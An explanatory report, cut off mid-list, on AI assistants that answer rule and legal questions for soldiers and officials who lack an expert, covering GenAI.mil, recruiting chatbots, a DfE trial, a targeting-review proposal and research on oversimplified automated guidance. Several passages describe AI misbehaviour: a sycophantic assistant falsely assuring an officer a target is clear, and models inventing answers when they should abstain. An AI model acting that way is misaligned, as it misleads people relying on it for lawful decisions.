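# AI advice on rules for soldiers and officials who cannot reach an expert

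## Who needs the advice, why the expert is missing, and what the assistants do

A rule assistant is an AI system that answers questions about what a law, regulation, order or policy requires or permits. Armed forces and civilian agencies now give such systems to their staff. The largest known case is GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

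AI advice could help most when people must apply a rule and have nobody to ask, such as a platoon leader with no radio contact, a supply sergeant whose base lawyer is away for six months, or a caseworker with a claimant across the desk. These people would also have trouble noticing a wrong answer, which causes much of the dispute over rule assistants. Some people want staff to rely on an assistant wherever the expert is absent. Others think no assistant should replace an expert, and a third group would allow assistants for some questions, with checks.

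### What a legal adviser does, and the duty to provide one

Military lawyers are the clearest example of the missing expert, because international law requires states to have them. They advise commanders on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how war may be fought. US forces call them judge advocates, and most other countries call them legal advisers.

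*Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a July 2021 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that in peacetime legal advisers mostly teach, and some help to review new weapons. In war they give opinions on current and planned operations and remind commanders of their own duties, which include stopping breaches by subordinates. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, adds in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021) that advisers should warn a commander unasked and offer a lawful alternative, so they need rank and access. US doctrine from 2011, quoted in FAS's *Joint Chiefs on Legal Support to Military Operations*, had them taking part in planning from the first intelligence work through to execution. Much of their value therefore comes before anybody has thought of a question, whereas the usual rule assistant answers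 only when asked.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to "ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders" on applying the Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach the troops. The ICRC also regards this duty as customary law, which means it binds states that have not joined the treaty and covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and objects to many parts of it, but Dinstein notes that it does not dissent from Article 82 and that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* confirms this. A Department of Defense directive, apparently an old one, was stricter than the treaty and called for qualified advisers to be "immediately available at all levels of command".

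Article 82 requires advisers to be available "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level", and each state decides what those words mean for its own forces. According to the ICRC, some states may put a lawyer at nearly every level of command, while others keep them at higher headquarters and military academies or call on them only as needed. Armies used to think the right level was the division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. Dinstein sees a growing tendency to post lawyers to brigades, which have a few thousand soldiers, and even to smaller formations that act on their own. The ICRC's *Availability of Legal Advisers* reports that the United States sent legal advisers into the field in Iraq in 2003.

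Nobody in this literature proposes a lawyer for every platoon. When an Israeli commission of inquiry into the 2006 fighting with Hezbollah complained that consulting lawyers in battle wasted commanders' time, Dinstein answered that the lawyers sit at the headquarters of large formations, not with small units under fire. That is a fair answer, but in giving it he concedes that small units never had a lawyer with them, only a link to one. He counts on digital communications to carry advice from headquarters to subordinate units with scarcely any delay, so the arrangement works only while those communications work.

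A lieutenant who cannot reach a legal adviser is bound by the same prohibitions as a general with a legal staff. The ICRC writes that the absence of an adviser "cannot justify any violation of IHL by any party to an armed conflict". The passage is about armed groups, which have no treaty duty to employ lawyers, but its wording also covers states. Commanders also remain responsible when a lawyer is present.

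### Why the expert is missing

#### Distance and broken communications

In *Empowering Army Leaders*, an article in the 2026 *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin*, Major Matthew J. Smith describes how US units could lose access to their lawyers in a major war. Smith is a judge advocate who earlier led tank and mortar platoons. He considers large-scale combat operations, the US Army's term for war against an opponent of comparable strength, in about 2030. Such an opponent would try to find and attack command posts. Units protect the posts by changing their layout and reducing their detectable signals, and communications become limited and unpredictable. Smith writes that there is then no guarantee the lawyer will be where decisions are made.

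Smith's evidence comes from the National Training Center, a base in the Californian desert where whole brigades fight mock battles. Brigade judge advocates there are rarely in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting, and are often in the main command post or further to the rear. Smith's source is one telephone interview, in November 2024, with a judge advocate who observes the exercises, so this is an informed impression rather than a count.

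Smith also wants to eliminate the radio call to the lawyer. In the article's account, information about a target now passes from a sensor to the lawyer at the command post, and then to the weapon that fires. Smith would send it straight from sensor to shooter, because one fewer transmission improves the unit's chances of survival. So "cannot reach an expert" includes some cases where the call would get through but the unit is better off not making it.

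Smith thinks the officers are not ready for that. Their legal training deals mainly with military discipline and a narrow part of the law of war. Smith also cites a January 2025 article by Beagle, Berger and Einhorn in *Military Review*, an Army journal, on the habits of today's senior leaders. Those leaders learned their profession in counterinsurgency campaigns. Their rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force) specified in great detail when a commander had to take part in a decision that might harm civilians. The three expect the rules against a peer enemy to be permissive and leave more decisions to the person on the spot. Smith fears unlawful attacks, lost public trust, and delay while people work out what they may do.

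The proposed remedy is training. Smith would:

- rewrite the Army's manual on legal support so that it requires lawyers to help train officers at every level;
- set up dedicated legal training teams in major commands, and place judge advocates in the schools that officers attend;
- build the teaching on exercises, simulations and real cases;
- assign more judge advocates to this work, including reservists.

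The article mentions AI only as one of the technologies that make the battlefield more legally complex. Smith's model is a brigade commander who told a judge advocate that no questions about the law of armed conflict would be left for the mock battle if the lawyer did the job properly beforehand.

Smith concedes, perhaps unnecessarily, that the plan does not fit easily with a Geneva requirement that legal advice be "reasonably accessible". Those words are not in Article 82, and its actual wording gives a state more room than Smith supposes. A harder problem is how much law an officer can learn. Dinstein points out that legal instruction is only one part of an officer's education, and expects even senior commanders to end up with no more than "sketchy legal proficiency", which is why advisers exist. If that is right, a gap will remain after the best training Smith could design. Smith does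 not estimate its size, and gives no figures on how often units lose contact or which legal questions come up when they do.

#### Staffing

A lawyer can also be missing from a headquarters with perfectly good telephones. In 2025 the US Justice Department used military lawyers as temporary immigration judges and as special assistant US attorneys, who act as prosecutors for the federal government. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, puts their number at roughly 600. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, speaks of "dozens". ("JAG" is the everyday name for a judge advocate.)

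Congress fought over the practice in June 2026. Early in the month Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the use of military lawyers in civilian roles. Two weeks later a proposal by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was advancing in the Senate. It would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to investigate how the reassignments worked. An audit could at least settle whether dozens or hundreds of lawyers were reassigned. The count alone would not show how many commanders went without advice as a result, because that depends on which posts the lawyers left and whether anyone filled them. The reassignments work against Smith's plan, which needs more judge advocates.

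#### Breadth

Civilian officials seldom lose contact with their specialists, but they have to apply many different sets of rules. A caseworker in an American welfare office may handle up to a dozen programmes, including food assistance, health cover, cash aid, child-care subsidies and help with heating bills. Each has its own forms, deadlines and definitions, and even "household" can mean different things. SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, generally counts people who buy and prepare food together. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, follows the tax return for most applicants under 65. The same family can therefore have different household sizes under the two programmes.

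An office like this usually has a policy specialist or an experienced supervisor. But nobody can ask about every line of every form, and a caseworker who has forgotten that an exception exists has no reason to ask about it. Researchers have run an experiment on AI advice with real caseworkers in this setting.

What an assistant would have to do depends on why the expert is missing. A unit without communications needs an assistant that works offline, and the unit may get no second opinion for hours or days. If the problem is a shortage of staff, the network still works and a lawyer could review the assistant's answer later in the week. The caseworker has both a network and a specialist, and would benefit most from a tool that flags questions that need the specialist.

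### Three kinds of question

Questions about rules also differ in how much of the answer the rule supplies. A lookup question requires finding the rule. An application question requires applying the rule to the facts, and a judgement question requires weighing things that the rule leaves open.

The question *May this purchase go on a unit card?* can be answered by looking up the rules. US military units hold government purchase cards for small purchases, and the card rules set spending limits and name things the holder may not buy. If the rules name the item, anyone with the current text can confirm the answer. The work is in finding that text, because a federal regulation, a department-wide policy, a service's own rules and a local commander's supplement may all apply.

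*May this benefit claimant deduct travel to a doctor?* is an application of a rule to one person's facts. Under SNAP, a household with a member who is at least 60 or has a disability may deduct that member's unreimbursed medical costs above $35 a month, including reasonable travel to treatment. The rule is short, and nearly all the possible mistakes are about the facts. Suppose a claimant aged 67 spends $20 on prescriptions and $40 on taxis to a clinic in one month. The total is $60, so the deduction is $25. If the claimant were 45 and had no disability, the deduction would be zero. It would also be zero for the 67-year-old if an insurer paid for the taxis, because the remaining $20 is below the threshold. Some states use a flat amount for those who qualify, which would also change the deduction.

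A unit out of contact has to use judgement to decide whether it may fire on a grain store that enemy observers are using. A grain store is normally a civilian object. When the Department of War announced the third update of the *Law of War Manual*, it described a legal duty to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, and a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Enemy observers on the roof can turn the building into a military objective. Food that civilians depend on has further protection under Additional Protocol I. That protection can lapse when the enemy uses the store in direct support of military action, but an attack remains unlawful if it would foreseeably leave the population to starve. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The unit's rules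 of engagement may also require approval from a commander it cannot reach.

The officer can know all of that and still not have an answer, because the answer also depends on whether the observers are still there, how much grain is inside, who eats it, and whether smoke or rifle fire at the roof would be enough. The law does not require certainty before anyone acts, and two competent lawyers could look at the same facts and disagree.

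These kinds of question overlap. The purchase question is a lookup only if the rules name the item. If they don't, a person who treats it as a lookup will keep searching for a sentence that does not exist. A lawyer works out which kind a question is without mentioning it, and a rule assistant must either do this too or leave it to the user.

### From question to answer

A rule assistant is built around a large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions put in ordinary language. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training, which may predate the current rule, and it gives the user no text to check. Most rule assistants therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from.

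Before anyone asks a question, developers collect the documents and cut them into passages, often of a few hundred words each. A program then turns every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Errors can already arise at this stage. The collection may lack last month's amendment or the local commander's supplement, or it may include the old edition beside the new one. A cut can separate a rule from its exception. Cutting is a serious problem for legal manuals because they constantly refer the reader to other sections.

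Suppose a sergeant types, "Can I buy a coffee maker on the unit card?" The software turns the question into numbers in the same way. But the regulation may not mention coffee makers, only appliances for personal convenience. The sergeant may also have left out a fact that affects the answer, such as that the coffee maker is for a clinic waiting room and not for the staff. A lawyer would ask who it is for. An assistant may ask too, if its designers built it to, or it may answer the question as written.

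The software then searches for passages that match the question. A common method scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its numbers and the question's. If *q* stands for the question and *d* for the passage, the score is *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), and a score near 1 means a close match. The software keeps the best few passages, perhaps ten, and many systems combine this method with an ordinary keyword search. Closeness of meaning doesn't indicate legal force, so a repealed rule scores almost the same as its replacement. A Navy rule may outscore the Army rule that the sergeant needs, and an exception written in general terms may rank eleventh and be left out.

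In the last stage, the software combines the question, the chosen passages and some standing instructions into a single text, and the model uses it to write an answer, often with citations. The model can drop an "unless" from a rule, or merge two rules into one that does not exist. It may fill gaps in the passages from its training, which is one source of the confident inventions called hallucinations. It may also cite a real passage that does not support its claim. When the passages contain no answer, the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person, but it may write a fluent answer anyway.

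Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If the documents, the question, the search and the writing each went right 95 times in 100, independently, and any single failure spoiled the answer, about 81 answers in 100 would be right (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). These numbers are only an illustration, and real systems behave less neatly. Newer assistants can search several times and rephrase the query when the first results look poor, which corrects some answers but cannot find an order that nobody loaded into the system.

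The three example questions are difficult for different reasons. A good answer about the purchase card depends mostly on the collection and the search, while one about the doctor's visit depends mostly on whether the user supplied the right facts. For the grain store, every stage can work perfectly and the model will still have only correct passages that do not settle the question.

### GenAI.mil

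The War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government (War Department, 2025). In its launch announcement, the department said that retrieval and checks against Google Search make the outputs reliable and "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucination, but it gave no measurements. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memo telling all staff to work the platform into their daily routines immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), the tool carries a reminder to double-check everything it provides, which is hard for a user with no expert to ask.

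GenAI.mil is a general-purpose service that staff use to draft, summarise and analyse as well as to ask about rules. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, so any unit can make a rule assistant from its own regulations. The service also has an official rule assistant. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) shut down GAMECHANGER, a separate search tool that held more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and began moving its contents into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Users got a trial version on 26 June 2026, and the office promised the full version for later that summer.

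On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude was also to be included, but that plan collapsed when the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, writes that staff can get "a first, second and third opinion" from the three models.

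Use has grown fast, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. Before the launch, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By May 2026 the platform had 1.3 million users and had handled 57 million prompts, or about 44 per user in five and a half months, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a million and a half people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The prompt count makes daily use on that scale unlikely, and so does a later official figure. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

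Two days later, Graham (2026) reported an even higher number, attributed to a top Pentagon official, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had in total, so one of the two figures is out of date or counts something else. Mazol's may be the outdated one, since the Department of War had already given 1.7 million in its announcement of Grok at the end of August. None of these figures separates questions about rules from other requests, such as editing an email.

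The platform also works only over a network, which matters for Smith's lieutenant. At its launch, GenAI.mil ran only on the department's unclassified network, for people with an official access card. Mazol said in September that the department would bring frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks too. The supply sergeant at a base with no lawyer can use the platform today, but a unit that has lost its communications, or keeps radio silence to stay alive, would need a model small enough to run on equipment it carries.

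## The case for giving staff an assistant

The main argument for rule assistants is that they should be judged against what people would do without them. A platoon leader with no radio contact cannot ask a lawyer and, without an assistant, will still have to guess, wait or hold back. An assistant that is wrong one time in five would be a reckless choice if a good lawyer were available, but here it only has to do better than the platoon leader would alone.

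Military lawyers themselves, including Smith, expect experts to be unavailable. The Lieber Institute's *The Place of Judge Advocates on the Next Battlefield* similarly says that commanders in a large war are unlikely to have "the luxury of the boutique legal advice" of the counterinsurgency years. Both Smith and the paper recommend more legal training before the war rather than an assistant.

The argument that AI can stand in for a missing expert is easier to find among people who build or run AI projects. Lieutenant Colonel Jon Nielsen oversees Victor, a chatbot that the US Army is developing for soldiers. IBTimes UK describes a demonstration in which Victor helped to configure electromagnetic warfare systems for a mission. Previously, a soldier would have had to find the right specialist or search scattered field manuals. Forces News, a British military broadcaster, makes the same case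 for a chatbot from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, saying that it answers at once when no human is available. Neither chatbot is a legal tool, but the same reasoning applies to legal advice.

Ryan Oakley, a civilian lawyer for the US Air Force, applied it to law in a short story for a writing contest. In *How AI Saved JA*, which has a postscript from December 2022, airmen who do not want to wait for an appointment "roll the dice" and search Google, until chatbots take over the routine questions. The story is fiction, but its guess about how busy people behave is believable. Many staff can now also ask a general-purpose chatbot through GenAI.mil, so a purpose-built assistant has to do better than that as well as a Google search.

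### What guessing, waiting and refusing cost

The sergeant who wrongly guesses that the unit card covers a coffee maker may have to repay the money, and an officer who guesses wrongly about a grain store may leave a village without food. Waiting can also do harm, because the observers on the roof go on directing fire at the unit while the officer tries to reach headquarters.

Refusals are harder to notice, because when staff fail to take a lawful action there is no incident to investigate. For example, the 67-year-old claimant's taxis and prescriptions justify a $25 deduction. SNAP benefits generally fall by about 30 cents for each extra dollar of countable income. A caseworker who overlooks the deduction therefore typically costs the claimant about $7.50 a month, and a claimant who has never heard of the deduction will not appeal.

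The military equivalent is a commander who passes up an attack that the law allows. It is unclear how often this happens or whether ignorance of the law is the cause. At an event on judge advocates held by CNAS, a Washington think tank, a former commander saw "a kernel of truth" in the complaint about over-caution, but attributed the caution to commanders, not their lawyers. If so, an assistant that confirms an attack is lawful may change little, because the commander was holding back for other reasons.

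Suppose that out of 100 questions, an officer alone answers 60 correctly, an assistant 80 and a lawyer 95. When the lawyer is out of reach, an officer who follows the assistant gets 20 more answers right than one who works alone. The break-even accuracy, above which the officer does better with the assistant than without it, is 60 per cent.

Suppose that the officer's 40 mistakes are all needless refusals, while half of the assistant's 20 mistakes permit something unlawful. If one unlawful act does as much harm as ten needless refusals, the officer's mistakes add up to 40 units of harm and the assistant's to 110 (10 × 10 + 10 × 1). The assistant does more harm despite being right more often, and the break-even accuracy rises to about 93 per cent, close to the lawyer's score.

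The argument is therefore strongest for purchase cards, recruiting paperwork and many benefit questions, and much weaker for the grain store. In the first three areas, wrongly saying yes usually does about as much damage as wrongly saying no, and someone can usually correct either mistake.

### Speed, consistency and the experts' time

The US Army has gone furthest with the idea in recruiting paperwork. Recruiters can ask an AI assistant called Staff Sgt. Star, or SSG Star, about rules, such as how to fill out a particular waiver, instead of searching manuals or calling a help desk. Dietz (2026), in *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting*, reports that the Army built it in under three months. By July 2026 it had about 12,000 authorised users, and the Army expected as many as 28,000 by November.

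SSG Star's developers promise answers in seconds. They also expect the chatbot to free up their own staff. Jeffrey Faulkner, deputy product lead for the recruiting software that contains it, says it deals with policies and procedures while the office's people work on more valuable projects.

An assistant can also make advice more consistent. Every recruiter's question goes to the same curated collection of regulations and policy documents, and a developer who removes an outdated document removes it for everyone. Nielsen has a similar hope for Victor. He believes brigades repeat one another's tactical mistakes because knowledge stays inside units. However, two recruiters who word the same question differently may still get different passages from the search, and an error in the collection can reach all 12,000 recruiters.

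Dietz gives no figures for accuracy or time saved, and a count of authorised users shows only how many people could ask SSG Star a question. The developers nevertheless plan to have it perform tasks as well as answer questions.

Supporters could also argue that an assistant has no career to protect. In December 2025, Wilkins reported in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that GenAI.mil had called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike "unambiguously illegal". This is only one anecdote, but a junior lawyer might have found it hard to give such a blunt answer.

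### The education department's trial

The UK Department for Education (DfE) tried an assistant on real questions and learned more about where it fails. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes the three-month experiment, which dxw, a digital agency, ran with DfE staff. A central team of specialists writes guidance on how to deliver policy and answers questions from officers in the regions. The guidance already contained many of the answers, but it was extensive and ordinary search did not find them. Answering these questions left the specialists less time for difficult ones.

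The project team built two assistants in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making chatbots. Officers first commented on a prototype's answers to old questions in supervised sessions. The team then improved the assistant, and officers kept diaries while using it for two weeks on new questions as they arrived.

The assistant linked its answers to specific sections of the guidance. This is one of the better arguments for these tools, because readers who can open the right paragraph don't have to rely entirely on the model's summary. The specialists could work with answers in this authoritative style, but generalists could not understand them quickly enough, so a later version used different voices for different parts of an answer.

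From the trial, dxw drew five tests for when an assistant is most likely to be useful:

- The documentation answers the questions, without any need for judgement, local context or discussion with other teams.
- There is a lot of documentation.
- The documentation covers one subject. Answers seemed to get worse when the sources covered many parts of a complicated field.
- The questions take some time to answer. An assistant saves nothing when people already remember the answer.
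- The users know the subject and are reasonably confident with AI.

Because the documentation must contain the answer, the assistant is limited mainly to lookups. It also needs knowledgeable users, which is a bigger problem for the main argument. According to dxw, users may have to reword a question before the assistant can deal with it, and they must be able to recognise a wrong answer. The trial's users could do this because they were the experts. They used the assistant to find the national guidance and added what they knew about the local situation. In some cases the assistant could not handle the guidance in enough detail to be much help even with that.

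The project also loosened a rule, which came from the local Citizens Advice charity behind Caddy, that a human should stay in the loop and the tool should not be opened to general use. Caddy is an assistant whose answers a supervisor checks before an adviser uses them. dxw now reports finding more situations where a model is as capable as a person, but describes these as small parts of longer tasks.

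This is a contractor's account of its own work, and it gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. But it openly describes failures, which makes it more credible than a launch announcement. It is some evidence that an assistant can help people who know a subject find the right passage. None of these accounts shows that people with no expert at hand make fewer mistakes with an assistant than by guessing. That larger claim is still an expectation, and the experiment with American caseworkers tested a version of it.

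### The VISIMO and West Point project

VISIMO, a Pittsburgh AI company, proposed a more ambitious tool for lawyers who are present but short of time. VISIMO (2022) announced on 11 January that it and the US Military Academy at West Point had won an Air Force award to develop a legal assistant for decisions on the use of force. The award was for Phase I, the first stage of a federal programme that pays small firms to develop technology with research institutions. The tool would analyse text and images to help judge advocates review targeting packages, the slide decks and pictures that describe a proposed target. Dino Mintas, the company's chief data scientist, argued that the lawyers' largely manual review "creates a bottleneck that endangers the Warfighter".

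Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point who worked on the project, made a more careful case in Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence*, an interview that probably dates from early 2022. Lawyers must absorb a lot of information about each target, sometimes very quickly, and people make mistakes. Nasu hoped the tool would highlight the important information and reduce those mistakes, but also called the availability of military lawyers in the United States "quite phenomenal" compared with other countries. If so, the argument that staff need an assistant because they cannot reach an expert applied less to American forces at the time than to forces with fewer lawyers.

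Alex Heit, a vice president of VISIMO, said in the same interview that a human would still make the decision. But he wanted the tool to tell that person that a strike was "the right step" under the law and that "we verified that". That is a legal conclusion, which goes well beyond finding a paragraph of guidance.

The tool did not exist yet. Heit said VISIMO was building a proof of concept and would choose the right data in Phase II, for which it was still seeking partners. Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates* also reported the Phase I award, but no Phase II award, test or fielded version has become public since. The Air Force still seems to want this kind of help. Its call for proposals *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes*, apparently from 2026, lists legal review among its keywords.

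### The Kunduz hospital

Heit's example of what the tool might prevent was the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. An AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at the hospital over half an hour. Investigators counted 30 dead, and MSF later reported 42. Heit blamed "a mistake with the targeting coordinates" and said another review might have stopped the attack.

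The gunship crew had the right coordinates for its target, a government compound that the Americans believed the Taliban held, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). But the gunship had taken defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and when the crew entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew searched nearby and settled on a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. Later, from directly overhead, a crew member entered the coordinates again and saw the real target. The crew asked the ground force for a description, got one vague enough to fit the hospital, and went back to aiming at it.

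A reviewer who checked the coordinates in the file would therefore have found no hospital. The danger was at the location the crew was aiming at, which only the crew knew for more than an hour. They sent that location to their headquarters a minute before firing, but nobody there plotted it.

Heit's suggestion fits an earlier stage better. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list since October 2014, and at least 35 people had received its location by email. Yet staff and lawyers did not consider the list when they reviewed the plan for the operation that began on 30 September. Software that compared every plan with the list could have marked the hospital on the map. But neither that plan nor any other covered the night of the attack. The gunship had also left 69 minutes early without the usual briefing, and an email with the no-strike locations did not reach the crew's computer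 until the day after the attack.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the ground commander understood the authority to fire in self-defence and wilfully misused it to attack ahead of an Afghan convoy, so ignorance of the rules was not the main problem on the ground either. The convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under attack. The aircraft's crew could see the convoy and had doubts. They asked which rule of engagement allowed the strike, and accepted the reply that it was self-defence. A rule assistant might have helped at that point by explaining that "softening" a target is not self-defence. But someone would have had to ask it, and it would have had to run on board because one of the aircraft's critical communications systems had failed.

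The *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, notes that the crew lacked ready access to the no-strike list. General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, chose a simpler remedy than the one VISIMO later proposed. Aircraft now have the list on board before take-off, so crews depend less on messages sent after launch, and more than 9,000 people received extra training on the rules (CENTCOM, 2016). An ordinary database can compare a location with a list without a language model, but the check works only if the crew enters the place they are actually aiming at.

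## The case against letting an assistant stand in for an expert

Some objections to rule assistants would stand even if the assistants quoted every rule correctly. The people who raise them, mostly law professors and military law researchers, accept that software can find a paragraph in a manual. But they doubt that this amounts to advice, and they worry about what happens to human advisers.

### Advice is more than finding the rule

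In a video that seems to date from 2023, Taylor Woodcock of the Asser Institute, an international law research centre in The Hague, gave ChatGPT scenarios in which an autonomous weapon fires at civilians, to see whether it could work out who was legally responsible. The chatbot listed many principles of the law of armed conflict, but then discussed whether the weapon could comply with them, although the law places those duties on people. For Woodcock, the issue was whether a commander who uses such a weapon can still carry out those duties, and the decision that matters may come well before anyone fires.

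The institute concluded that ChatGPT could list the law but not interpret or apply it. One session with a 2023 chatbot can't support such a broad conclusion today, because current models are far stronger and would probably avoid the mistake ChatGPT made.

Woodcock has since made an argument that depends less on the technology. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview about a doctoral thesis defended that March, Woodcock describes international law as "a practice" that people shape by interpreting it. Much of it consists of open standards, such as "feasible precautions", which commanders must use their discretion to apply. If that is right, even an assistant that always finds the correct rule cannot settle a question that requires judgement.

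Woodcock also belongs to LegAId, a new research group of lawyers and social scientists who study how language models will affect military legal work. According to the University of Amsterdam, commanders could use chatbots to look up their state's legal position, assess a planned operation, or write a report afterwards that includes legal conclusions. The group doubts that designers can easily keep people in control of the important choices. It also expects incomplete information and extreme time pressure to affect how far soldiers trust the answers. The project is funded by a seed grant, and these are its starting concerns rather than findings.

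Jonathan Kwik worries about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please their users. In Stories of Purpose, Kwik imagines an officer who hopes a target is clear of civilians. The assistant assures the officer that it is, but a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

In the grain store case, much of an adviser's work comes before the answer. Suppose the lieutenant types, "Enemy observers are on the roof of a grain store. Can we mortar it?" A legal adviser would want to know who saw the observers, how long ago, and whether the village still depends on the grain. The adviser might then raise things the lieutenant never mentioned, such as whether the platoon could move out of the observers' sight or whether there is time to warn the people nearby. Finally, the adviser would have to take a position, perhaps that the platoon may use rifles now but needs the company commander's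 approval to use mortars.

A chatbot run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services has already failed to raise an issue of this kind when the user didn't ask about it. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) asked the chatbot, Emma, whether a permanent resident could leave the United States for eight months. They had in mind someone who needs to nurse a sick relative abroad. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent residence. That is correct, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the five years of continuous residence that an applicant for citizenship normally needs. That warning was on another page, several clicks away. Blank and Osofsky, both law professors, think an attorney might have considered the wider consequences without being asked.

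Supporters can reply that this is a design fault. Emma sorted questions into topics and returned text officials had written in advance, whereas developers can instruct a language model to ask for missing facts and mention related risks. A military lawyer could also write a list of questions about food stores before the unit leaves. The lieutenant has to weigh the case with or without an assistant, and would probably do it better with such a list. This reply is strong if the assistant sets out what to consider, but weaker if it gives a verdict.

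But even the questions an assistant asks can mislead. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, examines the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Some of its questions sound like everyday ones but have a technical legal meaning, such as whether a trip was "primarily for, and essential to" medical care. The same is true of the question "Is the enemy using the store in direct support of military action?" A lieutenant who types "yes" has decided a large part of the legal case, probably without noticing.

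### Plain answers to complicated law

Blank and Osofsky's main complaint is that automated legal guidance, their term for government chatbots and similar tools that explain the law, makes the law look simpler than it is. They call this "simplexity", which they define in *Simplexity* (2025) as a government explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to reduce it.

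Blank and Osofsky took the idea of simplexity from their earlier work on tax leaflets. In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), they examined the automated guidance tools of every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023. They concentrated on Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant, which had more than five million visits in 2020. A taxpayer picks a topic, chooses from fixed answers to a series of questions, and receives a conclusion.

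One of their examples is a student with a university swimming scholarship. Under the offer letter, she keeps the money as long as she is eligible to compete, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements. The letter also lets the university ask her to appear at fundraising events. Her parents want to know whether the scholarship is taxable.

1. The tool asks how much of the scholarship was payment for services that she had to perform as a condition of receiving it.
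2. The parents think of the swim meets and the fundraising, and choose "All".
3. After some further questions, the tool concludes that the scholarship is taxable because she received it for services.

Under a 1977 IRS ruling, however, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university would let the student keep it even when she cannot take part, for example because of an injury. The tool includes no question about that. On a $20,000 tuition scholarship taxed at 10 per cent, the family would pay $2,000 that it may not owe. Blank and Osofsky say only that the parents could have had grounds to exclude the money, since the letter is open to interpretation. An honest answer would have been that the scholarship is perhaps not taxable and that the parents should find out what happens to it if she is injured.

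Their ten interviews with officials in 2021 help explain such answers. The officials wanted very short replies because, as one put it, "people don't read". Agency staff checked all the text before publication, so one official believed that none of it "could ever be inaccurate". For tools that direct people to information, agencies also counted a falling rate of "I don't know" replies as a success. That measure is worrying for a rule assistant because developers can improve the score by making it answer when it should abstain.

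Cauble tested how much the format alone affects people's conclusions. Her survey described a man with breathing difficulties who leaves a smoke-filled city on his doctor's advice but sees no doctor while he is away. It asked whether he could deduct the cost of the trip, which is unclear in the case law. Of 176 people who read the IRS publication, 77 per cent concluded that he could not, compared with 53 per cent of 174 others who worked through the tool's questions. The publication contains a warning about trips for general health that some users of the tool never reach. Results differed significantly in all four situations that Cauble tested, but the tool did not always do worse, because the details it leaves out would sometimes only have confused people.

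Lawsky adds in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that people come to think a chatbot is addressing them personally, which nobody thinks of a leaflet. Those who cannot afford a lawyer then lack personal advice without knowing it, which Lawsky calls "double ignorance". A caseworker who misses an exception is in much the same position.

Blank and Osofsky did part of this research for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to how federal agencies work. In June 2022 the conference adopted a recommendation based on it, ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). It encourages agencies to explore these tools but also to weigh the danger of oversimplifying the law. Agencies should:

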